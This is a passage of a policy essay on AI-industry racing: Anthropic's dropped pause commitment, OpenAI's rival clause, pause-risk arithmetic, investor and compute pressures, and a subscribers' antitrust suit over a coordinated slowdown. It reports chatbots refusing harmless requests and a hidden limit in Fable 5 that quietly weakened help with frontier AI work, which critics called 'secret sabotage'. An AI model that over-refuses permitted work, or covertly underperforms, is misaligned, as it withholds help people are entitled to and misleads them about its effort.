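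Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of ambitious but non-binding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a list of safeguards recommended for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections take the lead. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But it warned that other companies had copied the earlier policy and might now weaken theirs too.

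Kaplan attributed the policy change to the speed of Anthropic's rivals. One popular explanation, that users' complaints about Fable 5 caused the change, is wrong because the policy changed more than three months before Fable 5 went on sale. Khlaaf argues that the motive is commercial, and that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it no longer finds useful for marketing and wants to show that it is "open for business". That would give Anthropic a reason to care about customers, but not about refusals in particular, and its classifiers became much stricter after February.

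OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also has a clause about rivals. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

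These conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds in summary. But a rival's release triggers it, so the least careful of the leading developers can influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's safeguards deserve 2 out of 10, a company at 7 could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it is met.

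Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking the same view of slowing down as its February policy. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it regards slowing development as pointless unless the whole industry slows. This is roughly what one would expect if the company fears losing technical ground, since outside evaluators slow development only a little and a pause stops it.

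Kaplan's argument can be right without being right in every case. Let a be the chance that a developer's next model causes a catastrophe if it doesn't pause, and b the chance if it pauses and spends the time on safety. Let p be the chance that the pause lets a less careful rival reach that level of ability first, and k the chance of catastrophe if it does. Pausing reduces the risk when

(1 − p) × b + p × k < a

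which is the same as

p < (a − b) / (k − b)

Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the rival's risk is 5 percent, pausing is safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 2/4, or 50 percent. If the rival's risk is 21 percent, that chance has to be below 2/20, or 10 percent. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the danger from a rival that arrives second, which exists with or without a pause.

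The case against pausing unilaterally is strongest for a developer with a short lead and reckless rivals. It is much weaker for a developer with a long lead, which could pause for part of that lead and still be first. Every developer also has an incentive to believe that its rivals are reckless. Users' opinion of refusals is not directly part of any of the four quantities.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts the company's reasoning and adds that Anthropic also had financial reasons not to pause. In the month it dropped the commitment, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors at that valuation expect very fast growth. Its computing contracts also make pausing expensive. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon alone over ten years, or about $1.5 billion every eight weeks, whether or not it is training anything. A pause would waste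 only part of that money, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. A prediction market's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third to about 2 percent as the company revised its policy.

Shareholders may have less power to insist on speed than the June essay suggested. Under the prospectus, Anthropic's founders together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors. Investors can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders, so a decision to race would rest with Anthropic's leaders.

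Fear of an accident may also slow a developer down, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Nolan quotes the prospectus as warning that the whole insurance industry "may [not] have sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May, it could bear at most 19 percent of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster. The rest would fall on other people, so even a popular company would have too little commercial reason to be careful.

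### A race for users and a race for capability

Companies can compete for customers, and they can compete to build the strongest model first. Refusals directly affect the competition for customers, because a chatbot that turns down harmless requests is a worse product and a rival can win users by being more permissive. Pauses, security rules and the share of computing used for safety directly affect the race to build the strongest model, and customers may not notice anything for months.

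The two contests are connected because revenue from customers pays for research. As a rough estimate, suppose that refusals cost Anthropic 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $170 million, and that the company cut the full amount from its research computing spending of $8 billion, the middle figure assumed earlier. Research would have about 2 percent less computing, which would set it back by about a week if that computing triples every year.

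Anthropic wouldn't have to cut research at all, given its cash reserves. For a start-up that depends on subscriptions, the two contests may be nearly the same.

When developers and their staff explain why they race, they mostly cite capability. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he wanted risk prevention to have time to keep up.

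Amodei also blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", a phrase that could cover competition for users. Karpf (2026) agrees more bluntly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describing a few unrestrained companies racing for market share and investors' cash. This is the closest any of these arguments comes to the claim that customers drive racing. But Karpf's complaint is that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down, and a uniform slowdown would preserve its lead. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

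Karpf's observation also counts against the argument from refusals. If safety reliably lost customers, Anthropic, which had some of the broadest safeguards on the market, should not have been ahead. Its success can't settle the matter, because it may have been winning in spite of its safeguards. But it does mean that a strong enough model can make up for any customers the safeguards drive away.

Amodei had hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safest. That requires buyers to notice safety and pay for it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that buyers reward only the safety they can see. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, but the refusal was public and dramatic, and much of the press coverage treated it as a sign that the company could be trusted. Anthropic's valuation kept rising while SaferAI, which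 grades companies' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later.

This is a poor test of what investors or customers care about, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation would have risen sharply whatever SaferAI thought. The underlying point is still sound. Customers who don't know how well a company guards its model weights won't join or leave because of it. A company that cared only about the race for users would therefore have little reason to cut or expand that work. The pressure to cut it comes from the race for capability, where security rules slow researchers down.

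In one case, refusals were directly connected to the race for capability. Fable 5 had a hidden limit that weakened its help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack its safeguards. The company estimated, in figures quoted by Stratechery, that the limit affected about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Even a limit this narrow can cause a great deal of anger if it affects AI researchers with an audience, and this one caused one of the loudest disputes of the launch. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "secret sabotage".

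Some of those researchers complained that the limit would slow AI development, although that was more or less its purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed a different way to slow it. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard claimed that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition.

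That isn't quite right, because the leader could go on improving its models with human researchers and older AI, and a rival that used the best model could overtake it. The new leader would then have to stop using its own model, but the frontier would already have moved. Howard's rule would slow the leader and speed up everyone behind it, which might make the race closer and more dangerous. However, the rule exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position. A company that restricts others' use of its model for AI research while its own staff use it for that purpose is protecting its lead as well as the public.

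Stratechery extends this suspicion to Anthropic's safety reasons in general, pointing out that they keep coinciding with its business interests. Its examples are the storage rule, which gave the company data it could one day train on, and the limit on AI research. Stratechery thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe these reasons, but their sincerity isn't much reassurance if what they believe always happens to be profitable.

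One way to test this is to look for cases where safety and profit conflict. The Pentagon dispute is one, since Anthropic told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. The February policy points the other way, because the company gave up a commitment that would have been extremely expensive to keep. The storage rule gave a mixed result. Stratechery expected Anthropic to start training on the data if the rule didn't lose it many customers, but customers objected and the company backed away, so the prediction was never tested.

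### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Six days earlier, Amodei had published the call for a slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

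The lawsuit is thin evidence that users punish safety measures they don't see, although the plaintiffs are customers who object to catastrophic-risk measures that involve no refusals. Only four plaintiffs are named, and a lawsuit needs a claim of financial harm whether or not the people bringing it were ever tempted to cancel. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may decide to slow its own progress for the sake of safety, but they oppose an agreement to do it together, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

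The harm they allege is real in principle. Suppose a year of progress at full speed would make a subscription worth $10 a month more to its owner, and the companies halve their speed for a year. By the end of that year, the subscription is worth $5 a month less than it would have been. The shortfall averages $2.50 a month over the year, so the subscriber loses $30. Subscribers would not see this loss on a screen, and very few would think to complain about it.

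But slowing down for safety puts companies at little competitive disadvantage if all the leading ones slow down equally. A disappointed subscriber then has nowhere better to go, so no company loses customers to the others. This makes an agreement to slow down attractive to the companies, and it is also why such an agreement raises concerns under competition law. The plaintiffs argue that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers.

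Under the plaintiffs' legal position, each company may slow down only on its own, which the companies say they can't do because it would hand the lead to someone worse. The lawsuit cites the July statement by company employees about competitive pressure as evidence that the coordination began months before September, but the statement can also be read as a plea for government help.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and has described efforts to limit AI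 as part of a conspiracy. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or for an exemption.

A law that bound every developer would remove the need for a private agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for such a law. The table of contents of *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. None of the five governs what a chatbot may say to its users.
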